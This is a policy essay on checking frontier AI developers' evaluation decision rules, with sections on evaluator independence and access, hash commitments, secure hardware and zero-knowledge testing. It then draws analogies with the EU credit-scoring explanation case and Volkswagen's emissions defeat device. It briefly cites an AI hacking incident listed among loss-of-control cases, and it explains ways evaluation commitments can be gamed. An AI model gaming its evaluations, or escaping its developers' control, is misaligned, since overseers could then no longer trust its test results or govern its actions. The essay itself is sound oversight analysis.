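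There are decent replies to concerns about the evaluators' independence. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, though they accept free computing, which METR valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face review. OpenAI says it screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before showing someone an unreleased model. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. Evaluations have to be funded somehow, and in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the field needs a viable business model.

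The comparison with financial audits is limited because financial auditors work under licensing rules and established standards, and can be sued if they approve false accounts. Evaluators who refuse payment can also still depend on developers for access. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but its researchers still worried about whether developers would invite outsiders again. A ban on financial ties, such as the one in Illinois, therefore isn't enough on its own. It would help more if a regulator assigned the evaluator from an approved list and developers paid into a common fund. A developer could still object to a particular person on security grounds, but it couldn't respond to a critical report by hiring someone else.

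### Carrying secrets between rivals

METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the developers object that someone who has seen how one company trains its models might unintentionally help the other. The two developers have discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. CCIA Europe raised the same worry about the European Commission's experts.

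Some protections are easy to adopt. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices on OpenAI's premises, which makes it harder to carry files out. An evaluator can also send a separate team to each company and bar the teams from discussing what they have seen.

A ban on working for several developers would do much more harm. Evaluators who have seen several companies' tests are best placed to recognize when one company's tests are unusually lenient. If developer A allows one attempt per task while B and C allow ten, an evaluator who knows only A might accept its explanation for allowing one. The ban makes most sense for evaluators who see training methods, which a rival could profit from, and there is little reason to apply it to those who only read decision rules.

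Having employees watch the evaluators is worse. It protects files that the on-site devices already protect, and it would discourage staff from speaking openly. OpenAI's staff already have reason to be careful. The company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the case will probably hesitate to tell an evaluator about a test that went badly.

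### Asking without the power to compel

Invited evaluators can ask for a document but can't compel a laboratory to provide it. During Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. It can withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or compromise intellectual property. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

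The evaluators reply that they can make refusals public. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI won't confirm something an employee has said.

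There is some evidence that reporting gaps in access can lead a developer to disclose more. OpenAI gave METR's team a much fuller set of transcripts after the reviewers noted the gaps in a draft, when many people were waiting for the report. But a developer with less to gain from looking cooperative could accept the bad publicity. And even if a report states that the developer refused to show its decision rule, the regulator still doesn't have the rule.

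A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted the law to require investigations after sufficiently serious incidents, with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. The European Commission already has a version of this power, because it can demand documents and fine a developer for misleading answers. American states can seek similar access through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches discovery, the state could seek records that no invited evaluator has been able to demand.

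Private evaluators would still be useful to a regulator with such powers, because they know which documents to ask for and officials often won't. The regulator could order the developer to hand over the files and appoint the evaluators to read them.

### Fixing the rule before the test

An inspector who reads a decision rule also needs to know whether the developer wrote it before seeing the results. A cryptographic method called a hash commitment solves this problem with little computation. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 64-character string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest or to recover an unknown text from its digest.

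Suppose a developer wants to use the 50% threshold with one attempt per task.

1. Before testing, it writes down the rule: "The model reaches the threshold if it solves at least 50% of the tasks, with one attempt at each."
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, adds it to the text and computes the digest of the two together.
3. It publishes the digest with a date, and keeps the rule and the salt secret.
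4. It runs the tests. The hypothetical model described earlier solves 20% of the tasks, and the developer announces that the model hasn't reached the threshold.
5. Later, it shows the rule and the salt to an inspector, who recomputes the digest. If it matches the published one, this is the rule the developer fixed before the test.

The salt matters because there aren't many plausible rules. With thresholds from 1% to 100% and between one and 20 attempts, there are only 2,000 combinations. Without the salt, a competitor that guessed the wording could compute every digest in less than a second and see which one matched. A salt of 256 random bits makes that search infeasible, so the developer can publish the digest without giving away a trade secret.

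If the developer had committed to four attempts and the model had scored 59%, the developer might want to switch to one attempt and announce a score of 20%. But the new text would produce a different digest, and the inspector would notice.

The commitment doesn't show that the rule was adequate. A developer that chose one attempt from the start passes the check, even though an attacker who tries five times would solve 67% of the tasks on average. A developer could also commit to "we will consider the evidence as a whole", and the digest would still match.

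A developer could also cheat by publishing digests of several rules and later revealing whichever suits it, so a regulator should keep a register with one digest for each test of each model. The committed text should include the list of tasks and the test conditions, because otherwise the developer could keep the rule and swap in harder tasks. It should also specify how many times the developer may run the whole test. Even then, the digest can't prove that the reported scores are true, and the developer must still agree or be legally obliged to reveal the text.

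The same method would suit the US government's secret review. The NSA could publish a digest of its threshold and decision rule without revealing either, and a congressional committee could later check that the agency had applied the same rule to every developer.

### Testing a model that nobody can see

Evaluation is harder when the evaluator must keep its tasks secret from the developer and the developer won't hand over its model's weights. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's owner. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running.

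The developer and the evaluator would first agree on a program that runs the tasks, grades the answers and releases only the score. After both had checked the attestation, the developer would send in the encrypted weights and the evaluator the encrypted tasks. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, which was used to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

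The slowdown from confidential computing can be small. Zhu, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured it at less than 7% for most typical queries to a language model, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip.

Security is the bigger difficulty. In October 2025, the paper "TEE.fail" showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker can use those keys to forge attestations. If the evaluation runs in the developer's data centre, the developer has physical access, which puts the evaluator's tasks at risk. If it runs at the evaluator's site, the developer's model weights are at risk instead. A neutral site with guards and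 cameras would help, but both sides would then have to trust the site as well as the chip.

A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on the hardware. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights, run the model on a task, and prove that this exact model produced the answer, without showing the weights to anyone. If the proof also covers the grading and the decision rule, an outsider can verify the verdict too.

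Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, 100 tasks with five attempts each would need about five days if every attempt took a single pass. Hacking tasks need far more passes, because the model works through many steps and reads new output after each one, and the most capable models are probably many times larger. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) achieved up to a sixfold speedup over an earlier general-purpose system. That is useful but not enough to make such tests practical, so for now the method suits short tests on small models.

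A regulator doesn't need either technique to check a decision rule, because an inspector can read the rule. Secure hardware becomes worthwhile when the regulator wants to run its own secret tasks on an unreleased model. However, the hardware wouldn't show whether the developer had supplied the most capable version of the model, or whether the agreed program had drawn out its best performance.

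## Credit scoring: a person's right to the logic of a decision

Credit agencies also treat their decision rules as trade secrets. They turn personal data into scores that banks, phone companies and online shops use to accept or refuse customers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who has faced such an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided how this right applies when the scoring firm claims that the logic is secret.

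### A contract for €10 a month

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm appealed, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

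The information the firm had disclosed to CK was of little use to her and apparently wrong. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed a very good credit standing. But the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the firm had infringed the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, rejected CK's application because it thought the firm had told her enough, although the firm had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU in February 2022 to interpret the GDPR (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

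### What the expert wanted the firm to reveal

To enforce the 2019 ruling, the Vienna court had to specify what the firm must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data about CK that the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula behind the score,
- the value the firm had given CK for each factor,
- the intervals within which different data get the same value,
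- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

A hypothetical scorecard shows why the expert wanted all of these. Suppose a firm adds up points for three factors, and an applicant needs 45 points to get a contract.

| Factor | Intervals and points | Applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 25: 10; 26 to 40: 20; over 40: 30 | 25 | 10 |
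| Time at current address | Under 2 years: 5; 2 to 5 years: 15; over 5 years: 25 | 1 year | 5 |
| District | A: 10; B: 20; C: 30 | B | 20 |
| Total | | | 35 |

From the formula alone, she learns that the firm adds three numbers. If she also has her three values, she can check the sum, but she can't see why a 25-year-old gets 10 points for age. With the intervals, she can see that she would have got 20 points if she were a year older. It would be true to say that this scorecard gives the factors "equal weighting", but she couldn't even tell from that statement that she had failed.

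The comparison scores are meant to catch a firm that discloses a false scorecard. The expert wanted scores for at least 25 cases, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the CJEU's judges. If a false scorecard gives the right score for 90% of people, the chance that it matches all of 25 randomly chosen cases is 0.9^25, or about 7%. This calculation doesn't hold if the firm picks the cases, because it can leave out the ones that don't match. A complete list of cases from a fixed period would be safer. But the expert wanted the cases without anonymisation, so CK would have seen other people's credit data.

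### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives CK a genuine right to an explanation, covering "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The firm must give it in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. People need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively exercise their GDPR rights to express their point of view on it and to contest it.

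CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it, but the firm doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented scorecard, the firm could write, "You would have passed if you had been 26, or if you had lived at your address for two years." The applicant can act on this. For example, if she moved in three years ago, she can tell the firm it has the wrong date. A competitor that saw the letter would learn two interval boundaries, but not the points or the pass mark. It could learn much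 more by collecting hundreds of such letters, so a firm that gives good explanations to everyone loses some secrecy.

The word "actually" also matters, given what the firm had told CK. If the real profile differed from the one calculated by "equal weighting", the firm has to explain how it reached the real one. However, the CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list as the minimum that CK must receive. The GDPR's general right of access lets her check whether her own data are correct, but she may need someone with access to more information to find out whether the explanation is true.

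### Who sees the secret and who decides

If the firm thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the "allegedly protected information" to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs CK's interests against the firm's and decides how much she receives.

The CJEU took this procedure from its earlier ruling on personal data in lawsuits. It had held that a judge may need to see the data to balance the interests "in full knowledge of the facts", and can then order full or partial disclosure to the other side. The outcome can vary from case to case, but it should not be a refusal to tell the person anything.

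Austria's data protection act generally denied people access when access would compromise a business or trade secret of the firm or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case and a member state can't prescribe the outcome in advance.

The procedure puts the person at a disadvantage, as the Vienna court recognised in its reference. If only the judge sees the formula, CK can't point out errors in it and may be unable to use her right to contest the decision effectively. The Vienna court therefore asked what minimum information she must receive when the judge sees more than she does, but the CJEU's answer doesn't specify it. Parties get more access under the EU's trade secrets Directive in lawsuits over the misuse of secrets, because the restricted group that sees the documents must include at least one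 person from each side and that side's lawyers.

### What followed in Austria

Two weeks after the judgment, the data protection authority sent a circular to the trade body for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It told credit agencies to expect a high standard. Their explanations had to address the individual case, and a general description of their procedures would probably not be enough. An agency that claimed secrecy would have to submit the information it wanted to keep secret. The authority warned that it could fine companies that failed to give people access or to cooperate with it.

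The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in May 2025, in a case that began with a complaint in 2018. The credit agency claimed that its scoring method was a trade secret but never specified which information was secret. It also never submitted the information, despite the court's repeated requests, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025). The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its logic. The agency had also said that it had no specific scoring data about the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018.

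This shows that a firm can lose a secrecy claim by refusing to let the court test it. The judges never saw a real secret, so their ruling doesn't show how a court would weigh one against a customer's interest. CK's own case might have answered that, but no later ruling in it has been found.

In September 2025, the authority found that the agency KSV1870 had acted unlawfully when its fully automated rating kept a customer from getting an energy contract. noyb (2025), the privacy group that brought the complaint, reported that KSV1870 and the energy company must both explain their decisions in understandable terms.

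Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since narrowed the right. One of its two rulings of 11 June 2026 concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had thought it enough that such companies could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. Following its own ruling of December 2025, the Supreme Administrative Court held that a person can demand the logic only if a concrete automated decision had legal effects on him or affected him in a similarly significant way. The lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

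The other ruling concerned economic statistics that an agency feeds into its formula. A lower court had ordered the agency to disclose them as the complainant's personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this order aside, because using a general statistic to score someone doesn't make it data about that person. The court did not decide whether the agency must disclose such statistics as part of the logic of the decision.

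The requirement of a concrete decision can be hard to meet because the customer often doesn't know how the shop or phone company used the score. The OLG Nürnberg, a German appeal court, made this harder in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) by putting the burden of proving an unlawful automated decision on the customer. It reasoned that the credit agency can't see how its clients make decisions any more than the customer can. That is fair to the agency, but it requires proof from the person with the least information.

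The GDPR itself may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies refuse, or charge for, access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection. An agency might then argue that a customer who wants her scoring logic for a lawsuit against a phone company has such a purpose. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde expected the European Parliament and member states to negotiate for at least two to three years. The changes were still a proposal in mid-2026, with no known adoption since.

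### Reasons without the rule in the United States

American law gives a refused borrower less information, but she doesn't have to go to court to get it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and it can't just say that her score was too low. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. The official commentary allows it to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

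The invented applicant would learn from such a notice one factor that hurt her, but not how many points she lacked or that two years at her address would have been enough. Two lenders with very different scorecards could send the same notice, so a lender has little need to claim trade secrecy. No official looks at the formula as part of the notice procedure.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, revised it in 2026, with effect from 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes. The duty to give reasons is not among them. The CFPB:

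- removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group,
- weakened the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit,
- made it practically impossible for commercial lenders to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The change on disparate impact matters for secrecy because a notice about one refusal can't reveal disparate impact. Detecting it requires examining the scorecard, or its results for many applicants. If the law no longer forbids disparate impact, the CFPB has one less reason to demand either. Judges may have to decide whether the law still forbids it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

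### How far the analogy with AI evaluations goes

A credit score and a verdict on a frontier model both come from applying a rule, hidden from outsiders, to a set of measurements. An AI regulator can therefore use the Vienna expert's list as a rough checklist.

| What the expert asked of the scoring firm | The equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | The result of each attempt at each task |
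| The formula | The decision rule |
| The value given for each factor | The grade for each answer |
| The intervals | The cutoffs between grades, and the threshold |
| Scores of other people under the same rule | Verdicts on other models under the same rule |

The last row is harder to fill for AI. A credit agency scores thousands of people by one formula, which gives an inspector many cases to compare, but a frontier developer releases a few models a year and may change its thresholds between them. Some developers also have no formula to disclose, because they weigh the evidence as a whole. An inspector can recalculate a score of 35 from a scorecard, but can only assess whether a developer's overall judgement was reasonable.

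The CJEU's standard for an explanation would suit a regulator badly, because it spares customers pages of algebra they can't use, and a regulator with technical staff needs those pages. The standard is a better model for what developers tell the public. If the developer of the hypothetical model described earlier reported that it missed a 50% threshold with three attempts per task but would have reached it with four, readers would see how much the verdict depended on the rule, which thezvi could not find out about Mythos 5.2. They could also work out, under the example's assumptions, that the model solves a task on 16% to 21% of attempts, but they would learn nothing about the content of the tasks.

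The right to the logic of a decision doesn't extend to evaluations of frontier models, because it belongs to a person whose data went into a decision about her. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold for biological weapons is a decision about a product, and uses nobody's personal data in the relevant sense. Everyone who might suffer from a wrong finding has an interest in it, but even in credit scoring the Verwaltungsgerichtshof has refused to accept the mere possibility of being affected as enough. A regulator doesn't hold this right either. Data protection authorities don't need it, because the GDPR gives them a separate power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and binds their staff to secrecy during and after their time in office. An AI regulator that wants to read a decision rule needs a similar power, which the European Commission has and the American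 states lack.

The CJEU's procedure for disputed secrets is the part worth copying. The developer would give the full text to an authority or court, which would then decide what everyone else may read by weighing the value of the secret against the public's interest in checking the verdict. The Commission can already do something similar for documents in its own proceedings against a developer. The laws of California, New York and Illinois instead resemble the Austrian exclusion in that they allow every redaction necessary to protect a trade secret, however much the public needs the information.

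A legislature that copied this procedure would have to decide who can start a review. In credit scoring, the refused customer does. If nobody has an individual right, the law could require a review of every redaction or let members of the public petition for one. Hattingh noted that federal rules on hazardous chemicals allow such petitions. Automatic review would catch redactions that look harmless from outside, but would take much more of the reviewers' time.

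The procedure's main weakness in Austria is that it is slow. More than five years passed between the final ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the Federal Administrative Court took until May 2025 to decide a complaint that was by then more than six years old. The data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, is also short of money. It had 58 staff at the end of 2025 and expected its budget to fall from €6.1 million to €5.9 million in 2026. It now opens investigations on its own initiative only where it has a concrete suspicion of a serious breach. A scoring formula may still be in use after six years, but a frontier model will probably have several successors by then. A reviewer of AI developers' secrecy claims would need a deadline of weeks, and a rule that a developer loses its claim if it doesn't submit the secret in time.

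## Car emissions: software rules handed to approval authorities

Before selling a car, a carmaker must tell officials some of the rules its engine software follows. The software adjusts the pollution controls based on sensor readings, and both American and EU law require manufacturers to declare the conditions under which it reduces those controls. Much of this material stays confidential because it could show rivals how a company tunes its engines. The requirement only works if manufacturers declare every rule, and Volkswagen omitted one of its rules.

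### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

For an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was being tested, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described in a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The inputs included the position of the steering wheel, which nobody has to turn when a car is on rollers, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the barometric pressure. According to the notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

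When the inputs matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them much less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and respiratory disease, at up to 40 times the legal limit. Roughly 482,000 of the cars had been sold in the United States since 2008, according to the same day's press release, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA later added vehicles with larger diesel engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit, bringing the total to about 590,000, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

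The two agencies investigated the cars' emissions after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions about them. Officials had not discovered the software by reading Volkswagen's applications. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation. By then the cars had been on sale for about seven years.

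### The American duty to declare

A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each group of vehicles it sells in the United States. Its application must list every "auxiliary emission control device", which means any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to change how the emissions controls operate. EPA guidance has counted software as such an element since at least 1978. The manufacturer must justify each device and state what it senses and controls. If a device makes the emissions controls less effective, the manufacturer must also explain why it isn't a defeat device.

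A defeat device weakens a vehicle's emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, such as for protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, starting the engine, and conditions the official test already covers. The federal duty to declare is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, which was still in place in July 2026.

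Volkswagen could not have obtained a certificate if it had declared its software honestly, because nothing could justify software that checks for signs of a test and turns down the emissions controls when it detects none. The firm therefore left this function out of its application, and an official who read only the application had nothing to object to.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would also test cars in driving conditions outside the standard procedure. This soon led to a second case, against Fiat Chrysler. In its *Notice of Violation* (2017), the EPA identified eight undeclared devices in about 103,828 Dodge Ram and Jeep Grand Cherokee diesels. It had found most of the devices through its own investigation. One device shut off part of the emissions controls at highway speed, and another did so on a timer.

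The EPA had not yet decided whether any of the eight was a defeat device, but leaving them out of the application was a violation either way for every vehicle sold. Fiat Chrysler had the burden of showing that the devices fell under an exception. With a maximum penalty of $44,539 per violation, the omission alone exposed the company to a theoretical fine of about $4.6 billion.

The amounts in the Volkswagen case were larger still. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A separate settlement over the smaller engines was worth up to $14.7 billion, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, or about $30,000 for each of the 482,000 cars.

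American penalties multiply by the number of cars, which makes an omission expensive. California's SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation, and a frontier developer releases only a few models a year. If an AI law required developers to declare their decision rules, a fine on that scale might not deter one from leaving out a rule that would delay a release. A legislature could tie the fine to revenue instead. The American practice of treating the omission itself as a violation would carry over more easily. A developer that discarded some test runs without declaring it would be in breach, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

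The Fiat Chrysler notice also shows how to publish a finding about a secret rule. The EPA printed a short title for each device, such as "Full EGR Shut-Off at Highway Speed", and put the fuller descriptions in an attachment marked as confidential, because the company might claim them as business secrets. Anyone could learn what the software did from the title, but a rival could not learn the exact speed from it.

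### What the EU package contains

European officials were entitled to some of this information before the scandal. A 2008 regulation, as amended in 2011, required manufacturers of diesel cars to tell the approval authority how exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) worked, including at low temperatures, and how this affected emissions. EGR feeds some of the burnt gas back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so reduces NOx. For heavy vehicles, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011) required a "formal" documentation package that interested parties could request and an "extended" one that had to stay strictly confidential.

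Regulation 2016/646 then required manufacturers of cars and vans to declare their auxiliary emission strategies, the rules that change how emissions controls work in particular conditions. Manufacturers describe these strategies in an extended documentation package. A secrecy clause initially covered the package, but a 2018 amendment deleted that clause and introduced a common format and a common method of assessment. The approval authority must identify and date the package and keep it for at least ten years after granting the approval.

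Some member states worried that the deletion would expose proprietary information. European Commission's *Note on Access to Information on Emissions* answered them. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority may refuse in order to protect commercial secrets, but only after weighing the public interest in disclosure. The Commission thought the old clause could be read as an automatic refusal with no weighing at all. (The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule on credit scoring for much the same reason.)

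The Convention doesn't let an authority cite commercial secrecy to withhold information about emissions into the environment. The Commission argued that the package isn't such information because it describes how a control system works, not what comes out of the exhaust. On that reading, an authority can still refuse requests case by case. The argument is weaker for any passage that estimates how much a strategy raises emissions, because the estimate is fairly direct information about what a car releases on a cold day.

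A draft of the detailed rules for Euro 7, the next set of EU emissions standards, calls for such estimates. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) divides the documents into two parts, as the rules for heavy vehicles do.

| | Extended package | Formal package |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | The technical reason for each strategy, with evidence; the precise conditions that switch it on and off; its effect on emissions; how often it is likely to be active; software versions | A description and justification of each strategy, the parameters that activate it, and the increase in emissions |
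| Length | Up to 100 pages, plus annexes | No limit stated |
| Who may see it | The approval authority, at the time of approval and while the approval is valid | On request, all approval authorities, technical services, market surveillance authorities, recognised third parties and the Commission |
| Secrecy | "Strictly confidential" | Open to those bodies, with no general right for the public |

The formal package is meant to let an independent tester work out whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or a hidden one. The car would have to signal through its diagnostic port when an auxiliary strategy is running. If a tester measured high NOx while the car reported that none was active, the manufacturer would need to explain the discrepancy. Neither package has to include the source code, so even the approval authority relies on the manufacturer's description of its software.

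To link the description to the car, the manufacturer would declare a checksum, a short number computed from the software, and explain how to read it from the vehicle. An official could then detect a later unreported change. The checksum has the same limitation as the hash commitment described earlier. It can show that a car runs the declared version, but not that the 100 pages describe that version truthfully. The draft states that approval of the package does not prove that a car is free of manipulation.

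One clause of the draft lets the manufacturer keep the extended package if the authority agrees, but another requires the authority to keep it for at least ten years. The words "strictly confidential" also bring back the kind of clause the Commission removed in 2018 because it might breach the Aarhus Convention.

Under a more difficult provision, a strategy does not count as manipulation once the authority has approved both packages. This gives manufacturers a good reason to declare everything, since only undeclared strategies can still count as manipulation. But one lenient authority could also try to put a bad strategy beyond challenge. A court might not accept that, because the main Euro 7 regulation bans manipulation and detailed rules cannot override it. The Commission would also publish a yearly list of rejected strategies, which should make it harder for a manufacturer to get one approved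 elsewhere.

### The temperature window

Lenient approvals have happened in practice. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated the software in its European cars to make them comply with the law. According to Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate', Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal*, the update added a rule that made emissions control depend on the temperature. GSMB Invest, an Austrian company that had bought a Volkswagen van in 2011, sued to annul the purchase. Its case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *GSMB Invest* (2022), case C-128/20.

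As the Austrian court described it, the software kept exhaust gas recirculation fully active only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Outside those conditions, the recirculation rate fell linearly to zero over a further 10 °C or 250 metres. NOx emissions then rose above the legal limit.

The seller, Auto Krainer, disputed this. It claimed that the software measured the air entering the engine, which is on average 5 °C warmer than the air outside. Recirculation would then stay fully active down to an outside temperature of 10 °C and reach zero only at −5 °C. The two accounts therefore differ greatly on how much exhaust gas the car recirculates below 1,000 metres.

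| Outside temperature | Recirculation on the Austrian court's account | Recirculation on Auto Krainer's account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 12 °C | 70% | 100% |
| 10 °C | 50% | 100% |
| 5 °C | 0% | 67% |
| 0 °C | 0% | 33% |
| −5 °C | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the full recirculation rate. At 10.4 °C, which Auto Krainer gave as Germany's average annual temperature, recirculation would run at 54% according to the first account and at 100% according to the second.

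The laboratory test of the time would not have revealed any of this. It ran four city cycles and one out-of-town cycle under conditions inside the window, so the car would have performed the same on either account. The software only has to work properly in the conditions where tests take place. It does not have to recognise a test, which Volkswagen's earlier software did.

An official who has the rule can see which sensor matters, where the controls start to weaken and how quickly they decline. With weather records, the official could estimate how much of the year a typical car spends outside the window. The rule also helps the official choose further tests. At 8 °C, recirculation would be at 30% according to the Austrian court and 87% according to Auto Krainer, so one cold-weather drive with instruments on board could probably show which is right. Without the rule, a tester would have to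 try many combinations of temperature and altitude.

### An authority that accepted the rule

Germany's approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, already knew about the window. According to Auto Krainer, the authority had reviewed the update and considered the window permissible, and every maker of diesel cars in the same emissions class used one. In July 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the window was a defeat device. Temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal in the EU, and the law requires emissions controls to work in real driving.

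The German government and Auto Krainer relied on the exception for protecting the engine, arguing that recirculation in very cold or hot air leaves deposits that can block the valve without warning. A car might then suddenly lose power while overtaking. The Court accepted that a device could be lawful if it was strictly needed to prevent an immediate risk of this kind and no other technical solution existed when the car was approved. Ordinary clogging and ageing don't qualify because they are foreseeable, and the cost of a better solution doesn't justify using the device. A device that is active for most of the year under normal driving conditions can never qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

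The difficulty in this case was judging a rule the authority had seen. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt and the Court disagreed about what counts as normal driving and what counts as protecting the engine. A regulator that reads an AI developer's decision rule could misjudge it in the same way. It might accept three attempts per task because the developer has a plausible reason and every competitor does the same. Comparing developers would not reveal the mistake if they were all lenient.

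Under the Euro 7 draft, the conditions that switch an emission strategy on and off must follow from the technical characteristics of the emissions system, not from the limits of an official test. Similarly, a regulator could ask whether an AI developer based the number of attempts in an evaluation on what an attacker could realistically do or on what was convenient to test.

### Declaring a rule that nobody wrote

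An AI developer could also make a declaration like a carmaker's, setting out its usual decision rule and every circumstance in which it departs from that rule. The exceptions matter because they are easy to overlook. For example, Anthropic's earlier policy had an exception that depended on a competitor's safeguards. A developer with such an exception would have to state when it applies, just as a carmaker has to state the temperature at which recirculation declines.

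As with credit scores, the comparison works less well where a verdict depends on judgement. An engine controller follows written code, so an official can enter a temperature of 8 °C and calculate the result. Nobody can do that with an instruction to weigh the evidence as a whole. The regulator could still require the developer to record which findings it considered decisive, and then check whether the developer treated the next model consistently.

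Car law also gives officials a fixed standard, which AI regulators mostly lack. Legislators set the NOx limits and the official test is public, so only how the engine behaves is secret. A frontier developer usually sets its own threshold, so even if it discloses everything, officials may have no legal limit to compare the result with.

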